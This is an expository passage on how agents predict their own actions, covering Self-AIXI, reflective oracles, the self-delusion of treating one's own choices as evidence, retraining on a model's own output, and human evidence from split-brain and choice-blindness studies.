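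Self-AIXI looks only one step ahead, but learning to predict its own later choices can let it plan further. In another invented example, a robot comes to a fork where the right-hand path leads to a certain reward of 6. The left-hand path leads to a second fork, where left gives a reward of 10 and right gives nothing. Ignoring discounting, AIXI goes left straight away. Self-AIXI has never seen the second fork and starts with all rates of turning left there equally likely, so it values the left-hand path at 0.5 × 10 = 5 and goes right. Suppose someone then places the robot at the second fork. It turns left, because 10 is better than nothing, and its estimate of how often it turns left there rises to 2/3. It now values the left-hand path at about 6.7, so at the first fork it goes left. It has in effect started to plan two steps ahead, and the same process can extend its planning further.

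Catt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's. They also ran approximations of the two agents in five environments. The self-predicting agent did better in three and equally well in two.

Catt and colleagues assume, among other conditions, that Self-AIXI's mixture includes π_S, the policy the agent follows. This is realizability applied to the agent itself, and designers can't guarantee it just by adding π_S to the mixture. Adding a policy changes ζ, which changes the values in Q, so the agent may then follow a different policy that is also missing from the mixture. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) describe the same circularity for two agents that try to predict each other, and point out that Catt and colleagues assumed a suitable class of policies without constructing one.

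### Reflective oracles

Escaping the circle requires a class that contains, from the start, the agents that reason about it. Ordinary programs are too weak for this. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that gives a program answers it couldn't compute itself. The best-known oracle determines whether a given program will ever halt. But it covers only ordinary programs. Programs that use the halting oracle require a stronger oracle to answer the same question about them, and programs that use the stronger oracle require one that is stronger still.

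A reflective oracle answers queries about machines that can query the same oracle. A machine can query whether machine M outputs 1 on input h with probability greater than p. The oracle returns yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below, and it may answer at random if the two are equal. Meulemans and colleagues credit Fallenstein and others (2015) with proving that such oracles exist.

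Random answers let the oracle handle machines built to contradict it. Suppose a machine asks whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, and outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability t, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − t.

- If 1 − t is above one half, the oracle must always answer yes, so t = 1 and the machine never outputs 1.
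- If 1 − t is below one half, the oracle must always answer no, so t = 0 and the machine always outputs 1.

Both cases are contradictory, so t must be 1/2. The contrary agent could defeat every announced probability because it could react to the exact number. But the oracle's questioner gets only a yes or no, which a coin toss decides at the critical value.

The oracle also handles machines that run forever without an output. It assigns their missing probability to an output of 0 or 1, so a predictor built from it gives no probability to the sequence ending.

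An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions. It describes a machine that outputs 1 with a probability above one half exactly when the first action is worth more, and asks the oracle about that machine. If the actions are equally good, the oracle's answer, and so the agent's choice, may be random. The agent is then a machine with access to the oracle. Its mixture already covers all such machines, so its own policy is among its hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues used this method to supply the class that Self-AIXI lacked, as Wyeth and colleagues did at about the same time.

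Because realizability holds, the standard theorems apply to the agent's own actions as well as its percepts, so the bound on excess surprise covers both.

No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly, but for some such oracles a program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, though there is no way to tell when they have settled. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as an advantage over AIXI, for which researchers have proved less. They consider the agent's unlimited computing power a serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how the agent would deal with improvements to itself.

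Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI uses one predictor for actions and percepts, like joint AIXI, and looks one step ahead and relies on its self-model for the rest, like Self-AIXI. A reflective oracle lets the agent's hypotheses include its own behaviour. Wyeth shows that in this setting it makes little difference whether the agent has one mixture over actions and percepts together or a separate mixture for each. A policy machine and an environment machine can be joined into another oracle machine, and a joint predictor can be split into a policy and an environment. The two kinds of belief therefore agree up to a constant factor. If the factor is 1,000, the total log loss of one can never exceed that of the other by more than about 10 bits. According to Wyeth, Self-AIXI can approximately learn that it is part of its world, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it is not part of its world.

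He leaves open what happens if such an agent reads its own source code and becomes nearly certain of its next decision. The agent never assigns probability 0 to a finite history, so it can still work out what it expects after an action it is almost certain it won't take. But that expectation may rest on hypotheses it considers extremely unlikely.

### Sink or swim

The theorems guarantee good predictions only along the histories that the agent produces. Wyeth shows why this matters with an example he credits to Diffractor. An agent on an island would like to reach another island, but would much rather stay put than drown. It is an excellent swimmer, so its best plan is to swim across. But once in the water, it could also choose to sink.

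Suppose, with invented figures, that crossing is worth 10, staying 0 and drowning −90. If the agent expects to swim with probability s, jumping in is worth

10s − 90(1 − s) = 100s − 90,

so it will jump only if s is above 0.9. Its self-model gives a probability of 0.8 to "I take the best action everywhere" and 0.2 to "I take the best action on land, but sink in water". Jumping is then worth −10, and the agent stays where it is. If it were in the water, it would compare 10 with −90 and swim, so the true value of s is 1.

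Every choice the agent makes on land fits both descriptions, so the odds stay at 4 to 1, just as the robot's odds stayed the same when it shot at blue drums. But the robot eventually entered the hologram room, whereas the agent's forecast keeps it out of the water, the only place where it could discover that the forecast is wrong. The higher the stakes, the less doubt it takes to keep the agent on land. If drowning were worth −10,000, about a one-in-a-thousand chance of sinking would be enough.

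AIXI would jump into the water because it assumes that it will swim. Designers could give a self-predicting agent the same assumption, but Wyeth notes that the agent then couldn't reason about interference with its actions. An agent that really did panic in water would have exactly the same record on land, and its distrust of its own actions would save its life.

Random exploration could supply the missing evidence. Wyeth's proof that self-reflective AIXI learns correct values for its actions relies on the assumption that every action always has some fixed chance of occurring. Suppose the agent picks at random on 2% of its steps. On land, it then jumps by accident 1% of the time, and in the water it sinks 1% of the time. After its first accidental jump, it has a 1% chance of drowning, but it will usually swim. Seeing itself swim moves the odds on "best action everywhere" from 4:1 to about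 400:1 and raises s to almost 0.99, so the agent jumps deliberately from then on.

Catt and colleagues rule out this situation with a condition they call "sensible off-policy". It concerns the gap between the reward the agent could get from a given point and the reward it would get by behaving as its self-model predicts. The average gap after whichever action would make the gap largest must be at most 1 + α times the average gap after the agent's own actions, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ.

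With γ = 0.9, the limit is about 1.11. On land, the agent could still jump and then swim, which is worth 9 because the reward is a step further away, but it is predicted to stay, which is worth 0. So the gap after staying is 9. In the water, swimming is worth 10 and the predicted behaviour is worth −10, so the gap after jumping is 20. This is more than twice the gap after staying, so the condition fails.

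Catt and colleagues conjecture that their agent meets the condition except in exotic cases. Wyeth objects that the condition "essentially assumes the conclusion", because in this example meeting it would mean knowing that one would swim without ever having been in the water. Meulemans and colleagues report that the condition fails for Solomonoff mixtures, the very broad mixtures that these agents use when they are meant to be universal.

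### The self-trust theorem

Wyeth tried to replace the condition with one that is easier to interpret. His theorem assumes a deterministic environment and concerns the true description of the whole system, meaning the environment together with an agent that makes one-step choices in this way. It states that for any margin ε there is some δ such that an agent that gives this description at least 1 − δ of its belief will come within ε of the best possible reward. The agent would only have to be confident that it would keep choosing as it does now, not that its behavior was optimal.

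Wyeth has since added a notice to the post saying that the theorem is "currently broken" and that he doesn't think it is true as stated. He suggests that a cooperative reflective oracle might make a repair possible. The notice was still on the post in May 2026.

The error is in a step the proof repeats at each stage, where it replaces the value of the agent's later behaviour with the value of the best later action. This is valid along the path the agent takes, because the agent chooses the action it values most. But after an action the agent wouldn't take, the agent's estimates can be too low, and the replacement fails.

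The island example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent is 99.9% certain of the true description, which includes the fact that it stays on the island. To estimate the value of jumping, it has to condition on jumping. The true description gives jumping zero probability, so the estimate depends entirely on the remaining 0.1%. If that remainder consists mostly of descriptions in which the agent jumps and then sinks, jumping looks terrible and the agent stays, as in the true description. It never reaches the other island, even though it predicts its own action almost perfectly. Reducing the 0.1% to one in a million wouldn't help, because the estimate depends on how the remainder is divided, not on its size.

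A Self-AIXI agent that knew the environment and its entire policy, including what it would do in histories that never occur, would jump because it would know that it would swim if it were in the water. Wyeth remarks that the proof is simpler for an agent like this. But an agent can't learn what it would do in the water from a record of what it has done on land.

### Planning further ahead

Meulemans and colleagues offer another way off the island. Each hypothesis in their framework is a "universe", which gives probabilities to the agent's actions and to its percepts. The agent keeps one mixture ρ of universes and reads two things from it: a self-model, ρ(a | h), and a model of the environment, ρ(e | ha). After each action it updates the weight of every universe λ by

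w(λ | ha) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h),

and it makes a similar update after each percept. If the starting weight of every universe is the weight of its policy times the weight of its environment, the two sets of beliefs never influence each other, and the one-step version of this agent behaves just like Self-AIXI.

They secure realizability with reflective oracles and with a new oracle that answers queries about the mixture's own predictions. The new oracle doesn't arbitrarily assign the probability of endless computations to the output 0 or 1, but a machine can query it only a limited number of times for each output, so agents using it can't plan over an unlimited horizon.

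The agent may plan k steps at a time, assuming that it will take the best action at each and using the self-model only for what comes later. A two-step planner would leave the island in the original example, because it takes the maximum over its choice in the water. A longer swim would still stop it. Suppose the crossing takes ten strokes, missing any one of them means drowning, and the self-model gives each stroke a probability of 0.98. A one-step planner gives the crossing a probability of 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82, which is below the required 0.9, so it stays. A six-step planner assumes that it will jump and complete the first five strokes, and uses the self-model only for the last five. Since 0.98⁵ is just over 0.90, it jumps.

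Meulemans and colleagues prove that if the horizon keeps growing, the agent's behaviour becomes nearly optimal by the standard of its own beliefs, even without the condition about untried actions. Their proof assumes that the agent carries out what it chooses. If it doesn't, a longer horizon is a disadvantage. The one-step planner learned to stay out of the radioactive room because it averaged over its predicted behaviour inside. A two-step planner, like AIXI, assumes that it will carry out the action it plans to take inside, so it goes back in.

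A longer horizon also doesn't correct untested beliefs about the environment. An agent that trusts itself completely may still think that sharks fill the strait, and if it never enters the water, it will never learn that there are none. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any deterministic policy, there is a set of beliefs that makes the policy look best and that the agent's observations never contradict. For example, the agent might believe that any departure from its usual behaviour will end in disaster.

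A Bayesian agent has some reason to test such beliefs, because it may expect the value of the information to outweigh the expected harm of the test. But if it is sure enough of a catastrophe, it won't consider any information worth the risk. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting more active exploration methods, such as Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. An agent that thought there was a 20% chance that the strait had no sharks would then set out about one time in five.

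## Treating one's own actions as evidence about the world

Joint AIXI's own actions can change what it believes about its environment. That would be reasonable if someone who knew the environment had chosen those actions. For example, a stranger who sees a local skater avoid one part of a lake can learn something about the ice there. But a skater who turns aside at random learns nothing about the ice from having turned.

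The module in Alexander's robot took its own reasoning to be the cause of shots that a simpler program had fired. A model trained on records of experts can make the opposite mistake, treating an action it chose itself as the choice of someone better informed. In such an agent, the same network does both the modelling and the acting, because the agent does whatever the network predicts an expert would do.

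### Two doors

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) explains the mistake of treating one's own actions as evidence about the world with an example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, and an expert who knows where it is always opens the right one. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew.

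The model predicts the expert as well as anyone could. It gives each door a probability of 0.5 before the expert picks one, and then assigns a probability of 1 to the prize being behind the chosen door.

Now the model has to play by imitating the expert, so it picks a door at random. Suppose it picks door 1. Conditioning on the pick means treating it as evidence like any other, using the expert's probabilities of picking door 1 in each case:

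P(prize 1 | pick 1) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1.

The model now assigns probability 1 to finding the prize, and it would have done the same if it had picked door 2. This prediction will be wrong half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

They correct it by treating the pick as an intervention, written do(pick 1). In the theory of causation, an intervention sets a variable from outside and cuts it off from its usual causes. The expert's knowledge usually causes the pick, but this time a random draw caused it. The model's own probability of picking door 1, which is 0.5 wherever the prize is, therefore replaces the expert's 1 and 0:

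P(prize 1 | do(pick 1)) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5.

Choosing the right calculation requires knowing what causes what. If a host waited for the pick and then put the prize behind the chosen door, the model would be right to be certain. If the model had seen where the prize was before picking, both calculations would give the same answer, because the model could learn nothing new from its pick.

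### The general rule

Let θ stand for whatever the expert knows and the model doesn't. By the chain rule of probability, the joint probability of θ and a history of actions a and observations o is

P(θ) · ∏ᵢ P(aᵢ | θ, earlier history) · P(oᵢ | θ, earlier history, aᵢ).

If the expert chose the actions, every factor belongs in the calculation. If the model chose them, it did so without knowing θ, so its own probability for aᵢ replaces the factor P(aᵢ | θ, earlier history). That probability is the same for every θ, so it cancels when we divide by the total. What remains is

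P(θ | do(a₁…aₜ), o₁…oₜ) ∝ P(θ) · ∏ᵢ P(oᵢ | θ, earlier history, aᵢ).

The model should learn from the effects of its actions but not from the fact that it took them. To choose its next action, it averages what the expert would do under each θ, weighted by the probability of that θ. Ortega and colleagues point out that this amounts to Thompson sampling, and that the resulting policy converges to the expert's under broad conditions.

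They compared the two rules on a bandit, a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows the best arm but is careless, pulling it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. They ran each rule three times for twenty rounds. With conditioning, the agent found the best arm in one run, kept mostly to a bad arm in another, and in the third pulled a different bad arm in 19 of the 20 rounds and won only 5 times. With intervention, the agent found the best arm in all three runs and pulled it in 14 of the 15 rounds that made up their last five rounds each.

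Three runs are only an illustration, but the probabilities explain the pattern. Under conditioning, pulling an arm multiplies its odds of being the best, relative to any other arm, by 0.6/0.1 = 6. If the arm then pays nothing, those odds are multiplied by 0.25/0.75 = 1/3, so a losing pull still doubles them overall. Under intervention, the pull itself doesn't change the odds, so each loss reduces them to a third.

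AIXI avoids the mistake of treating its own actions as evidence about the world because it treats them as inputs, as engineers usually do in control problems. Self-AIXI uses its actions as evidence only about its own policy, which is sound because that policy produced them.

A language model can easily mistake its own actions for evidence about the world, because it learns from text whose writers knew things that the text doesn't mention. In a conversation, the user's words are observations and the model's words are interventions, but a model trained only to continue text treats both alike. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". When the model reads its guess back, it treats the name as coming from someone who knew who wrote the paper,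 and builds on it.

The error is small when the observations already reveal most of θ. For example, if the user pastes in the paper's title page, the guess no longer matters. Ortega and colleagues expect this to be the case in many practical tasks. The two rules differ most when the observations are ambiguous and the model can't collect more of them.

One remedy is to train the model with an expert present. The model acts, the expert reveals what they would have done in the same position, and the training penalises the model for giving the expert's action a low probability. Ortega and colleagues prove that a flexible enough model trained this way learns the intervention rule. However, the method needs a live expert, and records of an expert's past games aren't a substitute. If the expert opened door 2 in a recorded game and the model picks door 1, the record doesn't show what would have happened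 next. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, because those that start with door 1 come from games in which the prize was somewhere else.

### Expecting to play like someone else

Douglas and colleagues describe a related mistake about the agent's later actions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safe option yields a reward of 5, and a risky option yields 10 if the next move is right and 0 otherwise. The agents in the training data got that move right 30% of the time. A model that expects its own next move to resemble theirs values the risky option at 0.3 × 10 = 3 and takes the safe one. But it would have made the right move, so the risky option was worth 10. The swimmer who stayed on the island for fear of sinking had a similar problem, though its distrust didn't come from watching other swimmers.

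Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. Their definition doesn't compare expected values. It covers games that end in a win or a loss, and a model that chooses actions by answering the question "given that this game ends in a win, what comes next?" If π is the policy in the training data and s is the state of the game, the model follows the policy

G(π)(a | s) = p_π(a | s, win).

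The incoherence of π is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, added up over all states:

κ(π) = Σ(s) D(G(π)(· | s) ‖ π(· | s)).

It is zero if asking for a win changes nothing, and large if the model plays very differently from the agents it learned from. When the model plays that differently, those agents' results are a poor guide to how well it will do.

In the paper's example, a card game, a player chooses diamonds or hearts in each of three rounds. Choosing diamonds all three times always wins, opening with hearts wins half the time whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses. If the training agents choose at random, they win a quarter of the games they open with diamonds and half of those they open with hearts, so only a third of the winning games open with diamonds. The model therefore opens with diamonds a third of the time, even though it would always follow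 with two more diamonds. It wins two thirds of its games, but would win all of them if it always opened with diamonds.

This model is less extreme than the one with the safe and risky options, because it plays each opening as often as the winners did and so doesn't always reject the better one. The example also shows that κ measures the mistake only indirectly. The divergence is about 0.69 at each of the two choices that follow an opening diamond, where the model plays perfectly, and only about 0.06 at the opening, where it makes its mistake.

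### Retraining on one's own actions

Both mistakes come from the model treating other agents' records as its own, so an obvious remedy is to let it act, record what happens, and train it on the new records. Douglas and colleagues prove that this works under certain conditions.

One round of retraining corrects the first mistake. When the model picks doors at random, it finds the prize half the time. A model trained on those games predicts the prize with probability 0.5, which is the intervention answer, without being given any information about what causes what. The proof requires that someone place the prize afresh for each game, independently of the pick, and that the model be shown what is behind the door. The new records must also replace the old ones. If half the records still came from the expert, the model would predict the prize with probability 0.75.

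The outcomes also have to come from the world. If the model wrote both "door 1" and "prize", training on its own text would only strengthen the delusion. Ortega and colleagues give this warning about adding text generated by language models to later models' training data.

The second mistake takes longer to remove. In the card game, each round trains the model on the winning games from the round before:

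| Times the model has learned from wins | Opens with diamonds | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random play) | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The first round makes the model more cautious than the random players. But it also fixes the later moves, so opening with a diamond now always leads to a win. From then on, diamonds win twice as often as hearts, and the odds of opening with a diamond double each round.

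The general proof works backwards from the last move. By Bayes' rule, each round multiplies the probability of a last move by its chance of winning and then rescales, so after k rounds

π_k(a) ∝ π₀(a) · P(win | a)ᵏ.

The probability of choosing any move that is less likely to win than the best one goes to zero. Once the last moves are nearly optimal, the chance of winning after each earlier move approaches its maximum, and the same argument applies one step back. The policy becomes optimal in the limit, and its incoherence goes to zero.

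The proof assumes a game of fixed length with finitely many states and actions, where only the final state and action determine the chance of winning. It also assumes exact probabilities, as if the model had unlimited records and could fit them perfectly. The original agents must sometimes take each action in each state, because if none of them had ever played three diamonds, the model would have no wins with that action to learn from.

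Douglas and colleagues' main result holds, but their proof wrongly concludes that equally good actions keep their original proportions. Suppose two openings can both win every time, but the second needs a correct follow-up that random players find only half the time. The first round of learning favours the first opening by 2 to 1. After that, the model always plays the follow-up correctly and wins every game. Both openings now win equally often, so the ratio stays at 2 to 1.

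Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) had already proved a similar result in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*. In reward-weighted regression, an agent learns from its own past actions, weighting each one by the reward that followed. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, the agent learns only from wins. They proved that this method reaches the best policy if, again, the agent can represent its policy exactly.

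### The experiments

Douglas and colleagues tested both remedies on small Decision Transformers, networks that learn from recorded games to predict the actions that would go with a desired result.

The test for delusions used a padlock with 15 switches. The player flips one switch per turn until the switches match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game and the last five were random. The model first trained on games played by experts who knew the whole code and never needed more than 15 moves. An expert flips one of the last five switches only if it is in the wrong position, so the model learned to expect the lock to open after such flips, including its own. The researchers then trained it on its own games, with every failed attempt marked as such.

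They measured the delusion by the divergence between the model's forecast that the lock would open and the true probability. Retraining reduced this divergence from 1.39, the score for being certain of an event that happens one time in four, to 0.18. The share of locks the model opened rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%, so retraining mainly corrected the forecasts. The expert games were still useful, because a third model trained only on random play opened just 0.05% of the locks.

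The test for incoherence used noughts and crosses. A model with 2.7 million parameters learned from all 255,168 possible games, and the researchers then asked it to win against an opponent who moved at random. They further trained it twice, on 10,000 of its own games each time, and averaged the results over four repetitions. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5.

| | Score, going first | Score, going second | Divergence, going first | Divergence, going second |
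|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The model played better, mostly after the first round. Its incoherence fell and then rose again, ending slightly above its starting level when the model went first. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a fall only in the limit, as Douglas and colleagues note. But the experiment supports only the claim that retraining improves play, not that play improved because the model became more coherent.

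### Retraining in a noisy world

The theorem allows for chance in the game, but it concerns a model that pursues one fixed goal. Many practical methods train a model for several goals at once. They label each attempt with what it achieved, then train the model to imitate it as an example of how to achieve that. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) finds that these methods don't always improve the policy, and proposes a modification that does under some assumptions. *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives counterexamples in which repeating the process never reaches the best policy.

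An invented example shows how chance causes the trouble. A robot throws balls at two bins, and each ball lands in the bin it is aimed at 80% of the time. People ask for each bin equally often. Training pools all the throws, so half are aimed left and half right, and 80% of the balls that land in the left bin were aimed there. A robot that imitates those throws aims left on 80% of requests for the left bin and succeeds 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. Always aiming at the requested bin would succeed 80% of the time, but the robot never learns to do this, because each round of training still includes balls that landed in a bin by accident and so produces the same 80%. If the robot learned only from throws that landed in the requested bin, its odds of aiming correctly would quadruple each round.

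If its throws were 99% accurate, the robot would succeed about 98% of the time, so the loss would nearly disappear. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*. Repeated retraining reaches the best policy where each action's result is certain, and under further conditions it comes close where results are nearly certain. In other cases, a tiny change in the environment can abruptly change performance. Their analysis also covers Decision Transformers that continue to train on their own games.

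### Language models and their own output

Douglas and colleagues left the study of language models to future work. Later experiments haven't measured the two quantities in these models, but several have studied how a model responds to a record of its own actions.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word and asked them to keep a running total over many turns. They replaced the models' earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. An answer counted as right if it added the new number correctly, even to a wrong total. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect after a correct history, but also got worse as the share of errors in the history increased.

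One would expect this if the models used their past answers as evidence about the writer and continued as a careless writer would. In that case the hidden variable θ is the writer's skill. Sinha and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the models drift towards a personality that makes errors. But a general tendency to continue patterns would produce the same result, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

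The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. First, training that rewarded success at the task may have weakened the models' tendency to continue the text. Second, the models no longer saw their earlier reasoning, so they may have approached each turn afresh. Deleting the earlier turns also helped models that don't reason first, which supports the second explanation.

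Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested the remedy more directly by having language models play bandit problems. They showed the models histories in which one action appeared repeatedly. A model with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent action 96% of the time, regardless of its reward, while one with 27 billion did so 14% of the time. Training on the models' own reasoning and the resulting rewards reduced this copying from 70% to 35% in histories with up to ten repetitions, but copying remained common in histories with many repetitions.

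Such training can introduce a different fault. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning on bandit problems were more likely than the original model to abandon the best arm for good, because they settled on a favourite sooner. Once an agent stops pulling an arm, it gets no new records of that arm, so further training on its own actions can't easily correct the mistake. The convergence proof avoids this problem because it uses exact probabilities, so bad luck never eliminates a good action.

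An outside observation can correct a model without any retraining. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small model, number the records in a ledger as it processed them, without step-by-step reasoning. After at least 100 steps, he raised the number in one of its past answers by 10. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the false number. When he added a line stating the correct count before each later message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps. Because he repeated the line every time, the experiment doesn't show whether one correction would have been enough.

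## Evidence from people

Serval changed one of a language model's past answers, and the model went on counting from the false number. People also build on altered records of what they did, and some will explain an action that began in a part of the brain their speech has no access to. In other experiments, researchers ask people what they will do and then check whether they do it. The two kinds of experiment have mostly been run separately, so it is hard to say whether wrongly claiming past actions as their own leads people to mispredict later ones.

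### Reasons for someone else's choice

Surgeons have treated some severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. After the operation, an image flashed to the left of where the patient is looking reaches only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand but in most people can't speak. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux used this to give each half different information. They showed a patient known as P.S. a chicken claw on the right and a snow scene on the left, and asked him to point to matching pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. When they asked him why, he answered that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

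The speaking half of P.S.'s brain had not seen the snow. It had seen his left hand point to a shovel, and it gave a reason that would have made sense if it had chosen the shovel itself. Gazzaniga calls the system that produces such explanations the interpreter. Of all the human evidence, these cases are the most like Alexander's robot, because the speaking half was like a modelling part that could observe an action but not its cause. The cases concern explanations rather than forecasts, but P.S.'s explanation would support a forecast. If the experimenters had replaced the claw with a car and kept the snow, someone who believed his story about the shed would have expected his left hand not to choose the shovel.

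The evidence comes from a few patients who had epilepsy for years before split-brain surgery. It is also unclear how completely the surgery divides the brain. In *Split Brain: Divided Perception but Undivided Consciousness*, Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two patients who could report, in words or with either hand, where an object had appeared anywhere in their field of view.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people with intact brains do something similar. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when interviewers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour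 with the same common-sense theories an onlooker would use, and that these explanations are right only when the theory happens to be right.

Critics replied that the shoppers had no fair chance to notice the effect of position, because each made only one choice and the effect appears only when a researcher compares many shoppers. A shopper may also have been right that the last pair felt smoother, even if it felt smoother because it came last. In that case she knew her reason for choosing the pair but not what made it feel smoother. The cause matters more for forecasting, because a shopper who thinks she likes a smooth weave will expect to choose the same pair after someone rearranges the table.

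### Choice blindness

In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) call the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's article mixed, because it is among the most cited works on consciousness but left no experimental programme. They meant their own method to supply one. It can show that a particular person has explained a choice they didn't make, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment shows only that some people in a group must have explained their choices wrongly.

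Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. On three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. The researchers excluded two people who saw how the trick worked, which left 354 switched trials. People noticed 46 of the switches (13%) at the time. The total was no more than 26% even when the researchers included every switch that someone later claimed to have spotted, including claims from people who also picked out cards that had not been switched.

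People noticed the switch slightly more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the two faces were less alike. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between the explanations for switched and unswitched choices. Some explanations mentioned features found only in the face the person was holding, so they can't have been about the original choice. Others reflected something of the original choice, because they fitted only the face the person had first picked. For example, someone holding a picture of a solemn woman said that they chose her because she smiled.

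The same team got similar results on a computer screen. Twenty people who chose between abstract patterns noticed 19% of the switches. With women's faces, 22 people noticed 32%, and with men's faces, 18 people noticed 37%. Because noticing one switch puts people on their guard, the face results can also be counted only up to each person's first detection, which lowers them to 20% and 29%. Eye tracking confirmed that the people judging men's faces had looked at the pictures both before and after choosing.

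People might notice the switch but be too polite to mention it. Petter Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out. Interviewers asked increasingly pointed questions and finally revealed the trick, so participants had several chances to say they had noticed.

The researchers had roughly matched the faces in each pair for attractiveness, so many people may have had only a slight preference and little reason to check which card came back. Johansson and colleagues also concede that most people would have spotted the switches if they had been asked to look for them. Tasters caught more switches between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam than between similar jams, though still no more than half. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* extends the method to pensions and investments.

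The split-brain patient's hand acted on information that wasn't available to his speech. In choice blindness, the person did choose, but someone else changed the result, which makes it a human case of action corruption. People mostly behaved like the robot that accepts its record, rather than the one that works out again what it would have chosen. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people don't reliably check whether an action was theirs, but weaker evidence that their ordinary choices have hidden causes. Johansson and colleagues mention the radical view that made-up reasons are the norm, but don't adopt it.

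The study also included a small test of self-prediction. The researchers described the trick as a hypothetical experiment to people who had noticed none of the switches minutes earlier, and asked whether they would notice. Of these people, 84% believed they would.

### Forecasting one's own good conduct

Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou*", asked why people expect to behave better than their peers. They might think too badly of others or too well of themselves. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, reviews the results, which point to the second explanation:

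| | Forecast for oneself | Forecast for peers | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Vote in a presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Cooperate with a partner in a laboratory game | 84% | 64% | 61% |

In another of the experiments, students predicted they would give about half of a $5 fee to charity and that others would give $1.80. The average gift was $1.53. Cornell University News Service's *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001) reports that the gifts totaled $19.89, which implies only thirteen givers. The exact average therefore means little, but the daffodil and voting results don't depend on it.

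Dunning reports that people also have little advantage over strangers in predicting whether they are more likely than others to vote, a judgment that could be accurate even if they were too optimistic about themselves. People's own forecasts correlated with whether they voted at 0.51, and forecasts by strangers who knew five facts about each person's view of the election correlated at 0.48.

The mistake seems to come from what people leave out when they think about themselves. Emily Balcetis and Dunning described to students a research assistant spilling a box of jigsaw pieces. The students thought they would be about 90% likely to help, whether alone or in a group of three. They expected 72% of other people to help when alone and 50% in a group. When the researchers staged the accident, 50% of people helped when alone and 23% in a group. The students' forecasts for others were also too high,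 but the drop they predicted was nearly the right size. They knew that groups discourage helping but didn't apply this to themselves.

Dunning therefore advises people to forecast their own behaviour by asking what others would do, but in at least one case this would make their forecasts less accurate. *Are We More Moral Than We Think?* reports that people who had the chance to cheat on a maths task cheated less than a second group predicted they themselves would. Bø and Sjåstad (2024), in *Revisiting the moral forecasting error*, repeated the experiment online with 1,839 Canadians and then with 1,381 Americans. Both times, forecasts of cheating exceeded actual cheating by about 0.7 standard deviations. People expected others to cheat even more than they would themselves, so basing their forecasts on others would have increased the error. The error did not appear in a different cheating task,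 however, and an attempt to correct it failed.

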